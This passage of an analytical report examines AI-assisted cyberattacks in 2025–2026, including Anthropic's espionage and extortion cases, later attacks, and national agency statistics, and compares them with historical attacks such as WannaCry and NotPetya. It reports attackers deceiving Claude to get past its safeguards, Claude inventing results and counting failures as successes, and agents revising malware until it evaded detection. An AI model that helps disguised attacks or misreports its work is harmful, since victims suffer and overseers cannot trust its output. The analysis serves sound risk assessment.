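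China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as made without evidence, according to The Debrief's *Anthropic’s First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front*. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution when the story broke, as Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found the choice of Claude odd, because a state group that wanted secrecy could have used a private model instead of one whose maker watches for misuse. She suggested that the group may have wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Graham gave the simpler explanation that American models were the best available, because export controls had kept China short of the chips needed to train comparable ones. His explanation is plausible, but Anthropic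 was urging Congress at the same hearing to keep those controls.

The attacker's identity affects how much uplift the model provided, because a state can already hire skilled hackers. A model that replaces some of them adds less to a state's abilities than to a small gang's.

### What "80 to 90%" measures

The best-known figure from the espionage case is that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In the full report, Anthropic applied this figure to "tactical" work, meaning carrying out the steps of an attack rather than choosing targets and deciding whether to go on. The company estimated the share from the number and speed of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not publish the calculation.

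Anthropic also described the figure in different ways. The blog post applied it to the whole campaign. Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony, but in his oral statement he described it as the share of work "that previously required humans to do". These are different quantities, so their percentages may differ.

The human share of the work depends on how it is measured. Anthropic credited people with 10 to 20% of the effort. In one example in the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter model times, people supplied only 3 to 5% of the working time in these examples.

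The human share would be much larger if it were measured by difficulty. The group first had to build a framework, the software that gave Claude its tasks and tracked the results. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and that people had to do it. The 80 to 90% figure seems to leave this work out, because it describes what happened once the framework was running.

A model's share of the activity also includes attempts that failed. Suppose a model tries a thousand things overnight and one works, mainly because a person picked a badly defended target. The model did almost all the work, but the break-in also depended on the person's choice of target.

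Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team, though he called this figure preliminary. His estimate is more useful because it compares the attackers with and without AI, as the uplift reading requires. It doesn't show whether ten experienced people would have broken into more of the 30 targets than Claude did.

Anthropic's blog post first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate at least hundreds of times slower. A press report in the AI Incident Database still gives the original figure. It also quotes Klein as saying that the group ran the campaign "literally with the click of a button", but he told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

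The corrected speed is still too fast for a person, and Anthropic argued that the pace proved an autonomous model was at work. But ordinary scanning programs also send many requests per second, so speed alone can't distinguish a model that makes decisions from a conventional program that a person started.

### What outside experts disputed

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. After an attack, investigators often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or marks left in files, so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have attacked them. Anthropic's November report included none. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made this complaint in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. He also thought the AI's role was unclear and pointed to the low success rate.

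Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told his followers that the methods were all off the shelf and already detectable, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with coming forward but said that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in, or how reliable the results were.

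Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This would have helped those defenders, but it did not help independent researchers check the story.

Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the affair a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they govern.

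Anthropic gains from a reputation for powerful models and careful oversight, sells those models to defenders, and used the case to argue for policies it already favoured. But the account also embarrassed the company, because attackers had got round its safeguards, it had taken up to two weeks to notice, and its model had kept inventing results. The critics had interests too. LeCun worked for a competitor, and Murray disclosed current funding from Australia's Department of Defence and earlier funding from Google and Facebook. None of this shows that the attacks didn't happen, but it is a good reason to want confirmation from someone other than Anthropic.

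The dispute over whether the campaign was "autonomous" was partly about what the word means. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more work. The Council on Foreign Relations also acknowledged that people had monitored and reviewed the work, but still saw the campaign as the start of a new era. The campaign was autonomous in the sense that the model could work for hours without instructions, but not in the sense that no person was needed, and Klein agreed that people were still needed.

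People also disagreed about whether AI had added much to older kinds of automation. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other evidence makes Anthropic's account technically plausible, though it doesn't confirm what GTG-1002 did. Researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier in 2025 that automated large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. At the December hearing, Google's Royal Hansen testified that his company had found attackers using malware that called on language models during live operations, a development he described as "still nascent".

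Murray thought that AI-enabled attacks would continue, and that defenders would be foolish to assume the attacks would stay weak. Most people who hold the moderate view would agree.

### The two cases against the thresholds

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold for these attacks to cross, but other companies' frameworks and the laws do offer tests.

| Question | GTG-2002 (extortion) | GTG-1002 (espionage) |
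| --- | --- | --- |
| Did it disrupt critical infrastructure? | None reported; data stolen, systems not locked | None reported; data stolen |
| Was any exploit novel? | None reported | No fundamentally new technique |
| Were the targets hardened? | Not stated; the hacker looked for easy openings | Not stated; some large, probably well-defended organisations |
| Would it have failed without AI? | Probably not, but with fewer victims | Probably not, but with more staff |
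| What did people decide? | Goals, preferred methods and target priorities | Targets, escalation and what to take |

Hospitals, emergency services and banks all count as critical infrastructure, but Anthropic reported no interruption of service at any of them. Spies usually want their victims' systems to keep running, and the extortionist had chosen to make money by threatening to publish stolen data, so neither case tested whether Claude could help people disrupt essential services. Someone with the same access and a different aim might have done much more damage.

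Novelty is less clear than it appears in the table. Graham testified that the espionage campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques, but Anthropic described Claude finding a weakness in a target's systems and writing an exploit for it. The type of weakness was familiar, but the target may not have known about that particular one. Even if it was technically a zero-day, one flaw at one organisation is far short of the "many" hardened critical systems in OpenAI's Critical level.

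It's also hard to tell how well the victims had defended themselves. A large technology company may have excellent security overall but one forgotten server. A group that tries 30 organisations is likely to get into the weakest few, and its results there are little evidence of how it would do against the rest. The extortionist chose targets opportunistically, which suggests they were even less well defended.

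GTG-1002 comes close to OpenAI's High level. Enabling one operator to do the work of ten removes a bottleneck on the number of attacks, but people still approved the important steps, and nobody has published how hardened the targets were. The extortionist got past the same bottleneck, but probably not against reasonably hardened targets.

Neither case comes near the legal definitions of catastrophe in the United States. If all 17 organisations in the extortion case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold that California's law sets for a single incident. Investigation and repair costs would have to be more than a hundred times the ransoms for the total to reach that threshold. Human approvals in the espionage campaign might also have put it outside California's cyber clause, but not outside the European Code's broader description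 of cyber risk.

The last test, whether the attack would have failed without AI, is the most important for uplift and the hardest to apply. Anthropic claimed only that the extortion would have been more difficult and time-consuming for a person working alone. Criminals stole data and demanded money long before Claude existed. The espionage group could presumably have found ten skilled people, since states have run campaigns of this kind for years. In both cases, AI probably did more to increase the number of organisations the attackers could handle at once than to expand what they could do to any one of them.

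### What the cases mean for the three readings

Both cases leave the historical reading intact. They harmed real people, but nothing in them resembles a catastrophe under any of the definitions.

The two campaigns also provide little evidence for the autonomy reading. In both, people misled Claude about the purpose of the work and it did what they asked, so neither suggests that it would start an attack on its own. They are more informative about whether a model *could* carry one out. In GTG-1002, Claude linked many steps together and kept track of its work over several days. But it also invented results, and a model that treats failures as successes will have trouble finishing an attack that nobody is checking.

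The cases bear most directly on the uplift reading. They are good evidence that a publicly sold model, with its safeguards on, gave attackers substantial help in 2025. That counts against the view that models are useless to serious hackers, but it is consistent with the claim that they gave too little help to cause a catastrophe, since even a tenfold increase in data theft would not change the kind of harm done.

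Whether more attacks like these could add up to a catastrophe is a separate question. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI was "collapsing the time, cost, and skill" that attacks require, rather than creating new types of threat. If he is right, expected damages could rise a great deal while each incident stays below every threshold. Small hospitals and schools would suffer first, since they are least able to afford security specialists.

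### What a case report can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. If Claude helped a group break into even one government agency, then models can help with such break-ins, regardless of how many other attempts succeeded or failed.

It matters that the case is well documented, but Anthropic could see only part of what happened. The company has records of how people used Claude, but no direct view of the victims' networks or of other tools the attackers used. Some of those records are Claude's own reports of success, which were often wrong. This may be why Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" a handful of intrusions by GTG-1002 and that GTG-2002 had "potentially" affected 17 organisations. Readers outside the company saw even less. For example, the ransom notes and attack summaries in the August report are simulated, not the originals.

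A case report gives almost no evidence of how common such attacks are. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later collection of cases, that it picks the most notable and novel activity and that its examples "aren't typical misuse". Two strong cases in a year are therefore compatible with many similar attacks or hardly any. The published cases also probably leave out some of the most careful attackers, because someone who used an open-weight model on his own computers would never appear in Anthropic's records.

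A case report also cannot measure what AI added. In the same collection, Anthropic looked for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of attackers' operations. But investigators can observe only what attackers did with AI, and they have to imagine how the same people would have attacked the same targets without it. Klein and Graham did this when they made their estimate of a team of ten. They know the records better than any outsider, but the estimate would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published how they reached it. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give comparable people the same task, some with a model and some without.

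## Attacks reported in 2026 and what national agencies count

By late November 2026, Anthropic, Google and the European Commission had all described new attacks that used AI, and Britain's cyber agency had started to report on how common such attacks were becoming.

The evidence that AI took part varies in quality. Anthropic has records of what people asked Claude to do. Google has studied attackers' code and in one case found a whole attack system on a server the attackers had left exposed. The Commission has the traces that intruders left in its network.

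### Russian-linked espionage

Anthropic's September 2026 collection of cases covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage group, GTG-20006, focused mainly on Ukraine and military drones. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations among its targets, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. That count includes organisations the group had only planned to attack or had only examined from outside.

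The confirmed thefts were serious. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete developers' software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government's technology authority. All of this was theft of information, and Anthropic described no interruption of services.

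The group used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Claude carried out parts of some intrusions under the operators' direction. The people in the group mostly adjusted their agents' instructions. The agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and revised it until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise an attacker's malware, because the attacker then has to pay someone to write more. Anthropic thinks AI has now shifted that cost onto defenders, "at least in theory".

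Anthropic was more cautious about attributing this operation to Russia than it had been about attributing GTG-1002 to China. It called its attribution "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so there is some outside evidence for the operation, but the evidence of Claude's part in it comes from Anthropic's records. Anthropic also published some indicators of compromise that other investigators can look for, after critics complained that the GTG-1002 report contained none.

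### Extortion through suppliers

The extortionist of 2025 had potentially 17 victims. In 2026, criminals reached many more by breaking into companies that hold data for other companies. Anthropic suspects that these criminals belong to ShinyHunters, a loose collective known for large data thefts. They stole data from roughly 200 customers of a software supplier in one break-in, and from thousands in another. The thieves behind the first break-in also collected login data for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

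Members of the same collective took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In the case of an energy company, they claimed they could remotely control the current in car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reported this only as a claim, and extortionists gain from exaggerating what they can do. If it was true, the attackers had moved from stealing data towards interfering with physical equipment.

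Of these attacks, the theft from thousands of companies probably came closest to California's threshold of $1 billion in a single incident. To reach it, 2,000 companies would each have had to lose $500,000 in investigation, repairs and lost business, which seems high when the intruder was in their supplier's systems. At $20,000 each, the total would have been $40 million. The incident might also have fallen outside the law's cyber clause because humans directed it, and Claude mainly helped the attackers understand the supplier's systems and copy the data.

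### Flaws that nobody had known about

Novel exploits played little part in the cases of 2025, but at least three groups of attackers worked on them with AI in 2026.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, reported that criminals had used AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it the first confirmed case of its kind. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but mistakes in their work probably interfered with the plan. Google told the software's maker, which issued a patch, and The Next Web reported that Google's discovery of the exploit prevented the planned attack.

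Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. One sign was an invented severity score in the code. Models often make up such details, so the score is good evidence that a model wrote the code. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

Anthropic's evidence is more direct in the case of a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic could see Claude helping to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and the exploit then worked against at least four websites. The activist also used other means to take about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

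A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Their agents searched for unknown flaws around the clock, including while the operators were away, and one of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several flaws in its own test copies of a major security product. It also tried to break into equipment at government organisations in several countries, but Anthropic did not report that any attempt succeeded. The confirmed damage was more ordinary: the group obtained student data from an education company, citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and access to a retailer's live systems.

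Software built to detect intruders is presumably a hardened target, so this group came closer to meeting the zero-day clause in OpenAI's Critical level than anyone in the 2025 cases. But a few products are far fewer than the "many" critical systems in that clause, and people set up the search and decided what it would examine.

### The European Commission

The European Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after Politico reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the attackers may not have directly caused all of the disruption.

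Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, though the Commission notified some affected individuals. They knew of no ransom demand. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reported that the full extent of the damage was unclear. The attacker was unknown and, according to Cameron's *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (2026), might have been an individual or a group.

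The attackers almost certainly used AI. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed it, and an EU official told Politico that the team protecting the EU institutions' networks had identified a publicly available AI hacking platform. Unlike Anthropic and Google, the Commission does not sell AI models or defences against them. But Regnier's phrase "AI-generated" does not specify how much the AI did. The platform may have run the whole attack, or a skilled person may have used it for a single step. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that the EU had never before reported an attack using an AI tool.

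A week before the Commission's statement, the FBI had warned that criminals and states were using the same platform to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors around the world. Some attackers gained privileged access, which is normally reserved for administrators, less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The platform had been public only since July. The warning suggests that the Commission was not an isolated victim, but gaining access quickly does not mean that the attackers did damage.

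### A system that attacked on its own

On 16 November, Google announced in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its researchers had found an AI system on a server that attackers used to prepare their operations. Faisal's *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (2026) reports that the system monitored popular web applications for security updates, wrote exploits for the flaws the updates fixed, and launched them with no human involvement at any step.

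Patches already existed for these vulnerabilities, so they were not zero-days. But many organisations take weeks to install a patch and remain exposed until they do. That delay is more dangerous if attackers can have an exploit ready within hours.

The evidence that AI was involved is strong because Google found the system itself, rather than inferring a model's involvement from the style of some code. The damage is much less clear. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes the attacks as real, but an exploit can be launched and still fail. Google also had a commercial interest, since its announcement promoted its own AI defence product.

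In one respect, this case fits California's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack better than the campaigns of 2025 did, because this system could keep attacking unsupervised, while the operators of GTG-1002 approved each important escalation. But the harm would also have to reach the law's threshold, and a program that exploits unpatched web applications would have to succeed on a very large scale to do that.

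| Attack | Victims | Reported damage | Evidence of AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-linked espionage | Over 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail, drone technology and over 300,000 identity records stolen | Strong: Anthropic's records |
| Extortion by suspected ShinyHunters members | Software suppliers and their customers, an airline and others | Customer and payment data stolen | Strong: Anthropic's records |
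| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organisations targeted | Student and citizen data stolen | Strong: Anthropic's records |
| French-speaking activist | Political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records stolen | Strong: Anthropic's records |
| Criminals' zero-day, May | Mass attack planned | Attack prevented | Good for the code, weaker for finding the flaw |
| European Commission | The Commission and some of its staff | Personnel systems disrupted for over ten days | Strong that attackers used AI, unclear how much it did |
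| System found by Google | Web applications without the latest patches | Exploits launched | Strong: Google found the system |

### From no matching rise to "a marked rise"

Companies choose which cases to publish, so even a long list of cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. National agencies can judge this better because victims in every sector report to them.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

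Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, launched its annual review on 3 November. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne planned to tell the audience that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

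Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This statement and the one in the annual review may both be right, although they appear to conflict. The review covers the year to 31 August, so it would not include a rise that began in September. It also referred to all exploitation of software flaws, while the later statement was only about attacks that used AI.

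Suppose that British organisations suffer a steady 1,000 attacks a month, and over two months the number in which attackers use AI rises from 50 to 200. AI-assisted attacks have quadrupled, but the victims are no worse off unless those attacks do more damage than the ones they replaced. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI. A public hacking platform probably leaves similar traces wherever people use it, so an agency that has learned to recognise them will find more cases even if attackers do nothing new. Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the NCSC had reports from organisations across multiple sectors, but the word "marked" doesn't specify how large the rise was.

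### Old weaknesses and easy targets

The NCSC wrote that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although future tools might be quieter. Some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

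Most of these are not the hardened targets in OpenAI's definitions. The NCSC found "an uplift in capability", but it came from speed, persistence and low cost. An agent can check every possible way into a system, while a person would lose interest and stop. This supports the moderate view's claim about the size of any single attack, but also means that organisations with poor security can expect more break-ins.

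The attacks were preventable, but that is reassuring only if organisations act to prevent similar ones. Horne blamed the growing threat on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long. A hospital that depends on old equipment may know what it should replace but lack the money to replace it.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave another reason why defenders could struggle, saying that they "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attacker's agent gets quick feedback on whether an exploit worked, but a defender's agent often gets no clear sign that it has made a network safer. A mistake by the defender can also shut down the systems it is meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action.

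The annual review was more optimistic about the long run. The NCSC expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage", since they own their systems and can change them, but only if they invested in using it. Amodei set a similar condition for his hope that cyber defence could keep up. In one British project, AI tested live government networks and found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The government found them first, but AI-assisted attackers might have found the same ones.

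### What the agency's forecasts imply about 2026

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers current trends and the years to 2028, and draws on both classified intelligence and public sources. The annual review called it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

That forecast also suggests that the NCSC had not yet seen such an attack, since it would otherwise have had little reason to predict one, although it might keep a recent case secret. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, is consistent with this. The agency thought AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In May 2025 the NCSC had already expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more intense,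 so the reports of autumn 2026 appear to confirm what it expected.

In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said that more than 200 incidents had affected Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, or about four a week. The agency believed that states were linked to around 75% of them. The total covers attacks of every kind, with or without AI. Such attacks are common enough that an AI-assisted one does not count as a catastrophe just because it reaches critical infrastructure.

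### Flaws found and flaws exploited

Some statistics count software flaws instead of attacks, and they can show what share of known flaws attackers exploit. Even when that share is low and steady, the number of exploited flaws rises if the total number of known flaws does. For example, if researchers record 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploit 1% of each year's flaws, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

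The number of victims doesn't necessarily double too. Attackers might spread the same number of attacks over more flaws, and one flaw in a program that every hospital runs matters more than hundreds of flaws in programs that hardly anyone uses. The figure for the later year may also grow, because attackers sometimes start using a flaw long after researchers have recorded it.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. This can be consistent with the September observation that attacks had not risen in line with patches, because attackers could exploit each flaw sooner after its discovery without carrying out more attacks.

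Once a flaw is recorded, somebody can fix it. Much of the record level of patching in 2026 may come from defenders using AI to find flaws before attackers do, as Cotra proposed. The number of recorded flaws doesn't show whether this is enough, because the danger depends on how many organisations install the patches in time.

### What the counts miss

Some victims never report an attack, and others report late. The Commission took four weeks to confirm its own case and did so only after a newspaper reported it. Regnier denied hiding anything and argued that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. A private company with worried customers has a stronger reason to keep quiet, at least where the law doesn't require it to report.

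Espionage is even harder to count because victims don't notice it when it succeeds. The NCSC detected the attacks of autumn 2026 partly because they were noisy, so its count probably overrepresents careless attackers. GTG-20006 had agents working continuously to keep its programs undetected. Groups like that may be more dangerous than careless ones, and they may appear in the statistics months late or never.

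AI companies see some activity that governments can't. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, an average of about 16 a week. This count can't be converted into a number of attackers or attacks, because one criminal may open 20 accounts or use a single account to attack 20 companies. The activist who attacked European parties spent a month using access that belonged to legitimate customers, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. The NCSC also named cheap open models as one reason attacks had become so inexpensive. Attackers who run these models on their own computers don't appear in any AI company's records.

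Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without AI. Last year's total is a poor baseline, because the number of criminals, the price of stolen data and relations between states also change from year to year. A count also gives every incident the same weight. A ten-day payroll outage and the theft of a terabyte of personal data each add one to the total, although one may cost a hundred times as much as the other.

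### Different in kind or only in number

Attackers caused the same kind of harm in 2026 as in 2025 by stealing data, demanding money and spying. The disruption at the Commission went beyond the two earlier campaigns, which left their victims' systems running, but ransomware gangs had been causing worse outages for years without AI. None of the attacks in the table is reported to have killed anyone or stopped an essential public service.

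The number of people harmed per attack probably grew. Two campaigns together targeted fewer than 50 organisations, while one theft reached thousands through a single supplier. The range of attackers also widened. Anthropic wrote that the way of working it had documented in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One would expect this if AI mainly reduces the effort that skilled work takes.

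The clearest differences in kind are in what the attackers' AI could do. People still directed the campaigns of 2025, but a year later Google found a system that could do a narrower job, attacking recently patched software, without human involvement. Zero-days went from nearly absent in AI-assisted attacks to a small part of them. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for February credited AI with "productivity gains" for attackers at the end of 2025. But by the third quarter, according to CyberInsider, Google was describing a criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

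The evidence on harm and the evidence on capability support different conclusions about the moderate view. The historical reading easily fits the year's events. The uplift reading also fits, but less securely, because an attacker who can find new flaws with little effort depends less on victims' carelessness. There is little evidence on the autonomy reading. Google's system ran without supervision, but attackers had built it to attack, which is different from a model deciding to do so.

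The attackers in Anthropic's cases were also not using the company's strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos and credited Mythos' safeguards with greatly reducing its ability to do harmful work. At least one criminal sought a stronger model. After trying to extort between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, he attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

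## How past cyberattacks compare with a catastrophe

In most of the reported cases, AI helped attackers get into systems and copy what they found. The danger depends on what usually follows a break-in. Hackers had been getting into power companies, hospitals and factories for years before language models could help them, and even their worst attacks fell far short of causing mass death. Nobody has reported that AI played a part in any of the attacks described in this section.

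### Blackouts, locked hospitals and idle factories

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They had broken into three regional power companies and taken over their industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. Staff drove to the substations and restored the supply by hand within about six hours. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Neither attack caused any known deaths. Joe Slowik of the security firm Dragos later argued that the attackers in 2016 had hoped to do lasting damage to equipment but failed. If he is right, a skilled group that had access and time, and intended to cause destruction, caused only an hour's blackout.

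WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files and demands money to release them. On 12 May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS was not a specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 hospital trusts, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. The disruption lasted a week, and it could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way on the first evening to stop the program from locking more devices.

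*Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2018) estimates that the WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million, of which £73 million was for computer support and £19 million for lost care. The report stresses that the estimate is approximate. Columbia SIPA (2022) puts worldwide losses at about $4 billion.

The evidence on deaths from WannaCry is mixed. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% during the week of the attack, with no rise in deaths in emergency departments. They called this a crude measure of harm, and it would miss a patient who died on a ward, or a year later because of a delayed cancer diagnosis. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* linked disruption from WannaCry to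 a higher hospital mortality index in 2017. But a week's disruption seems unlikely to explain much of a year's deaths, and hospitals that had neglected their computers may have had other problems too.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. About 80% of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The program also spread to multinational companies. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent.

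The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. A list carried by Zinio includes losses of $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. The six companies on the list lost about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimated damage fell on victims it doesn't name. The figures for individual companies are also uncertain. Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers and settled the dispute in 2024 (Paganini, 2024, *Merck settles with insurers regarding a $1.4 billion claim over NotPetya damages*).

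NotPetya also hurt companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that losses among the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Some victims also recovered slowly. FedEx still had affected systems in September, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*. Even so, nobody has firmly linked a death to NotPetya.

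In two more recent cases, attackers caused losses on this scale by stopping one company's operations. Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. After criminals attacked it in February 2024, some hospitals and clinics went weeks without normal payments, and some patients had trouble getting prescriptions. The company paid a ransom of $22 million, but its owner, UnitedHealth, put its costs for the year at about $3.1 billion. The attackers also took data on roughly 190 million people. There are no confirmed deaths, though a death caused by a late prescription would be hard to trace.

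The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover halted production for five weeks from 1 September 2025. According to MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025), analysts at Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that it cost £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected 5,000 businesses. They did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. Wells (2025) gives their modelled cost range as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The centre still placed the attack only in the third of its five categories, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025).

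### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

Money is a poor measure of the harm from an attack on a hospital, and researchers have only recently been able to estimate the deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Hospitals don't know when an attack is coming, so they can't change which patients they admit beforehand. Neprash told the podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that she thought of the attacks as a natural experiment because they were unpredictable.

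The researchers first compared patients who were in a hospital when the attack began with patients whose stay had already ended. Patients who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those with shorter stays, so some difference in deaths would exist without an attack. To remove it, the researchers measured the same difference at other hospitals in the same state and subtracted it:

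effect of the attack = (deaths among patients present − deaths among earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at other hospitals

The appendix by Neprash and colleagues covers 148 attacked hospitals. The death rate among patients in these hospitals when an attack began was 3.95 percentage points higher than among earlier patients. At comparison hospitals the difference was 2.77 points, which leaves 1.18 points attributable to the attack. Adjusting for age, illness and type of treatment raised the estimate to 1.27 points, an increase of about 34% over the average death rate of 3.74%. Using hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison gave an increase of about 38%. These estimates imply 13 or 14 more deaths per 1,000 patients in hospital when an attack begins.

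This is good evidence that ransomware kills people, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the main comparison, the standard errors are consistent with a rise of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. In an earlier working paper with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated the rise at about 21% with one comparison group and 36% with the other. They also found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some patients who died during attacks may have been ill enough to die within weeks anyway.

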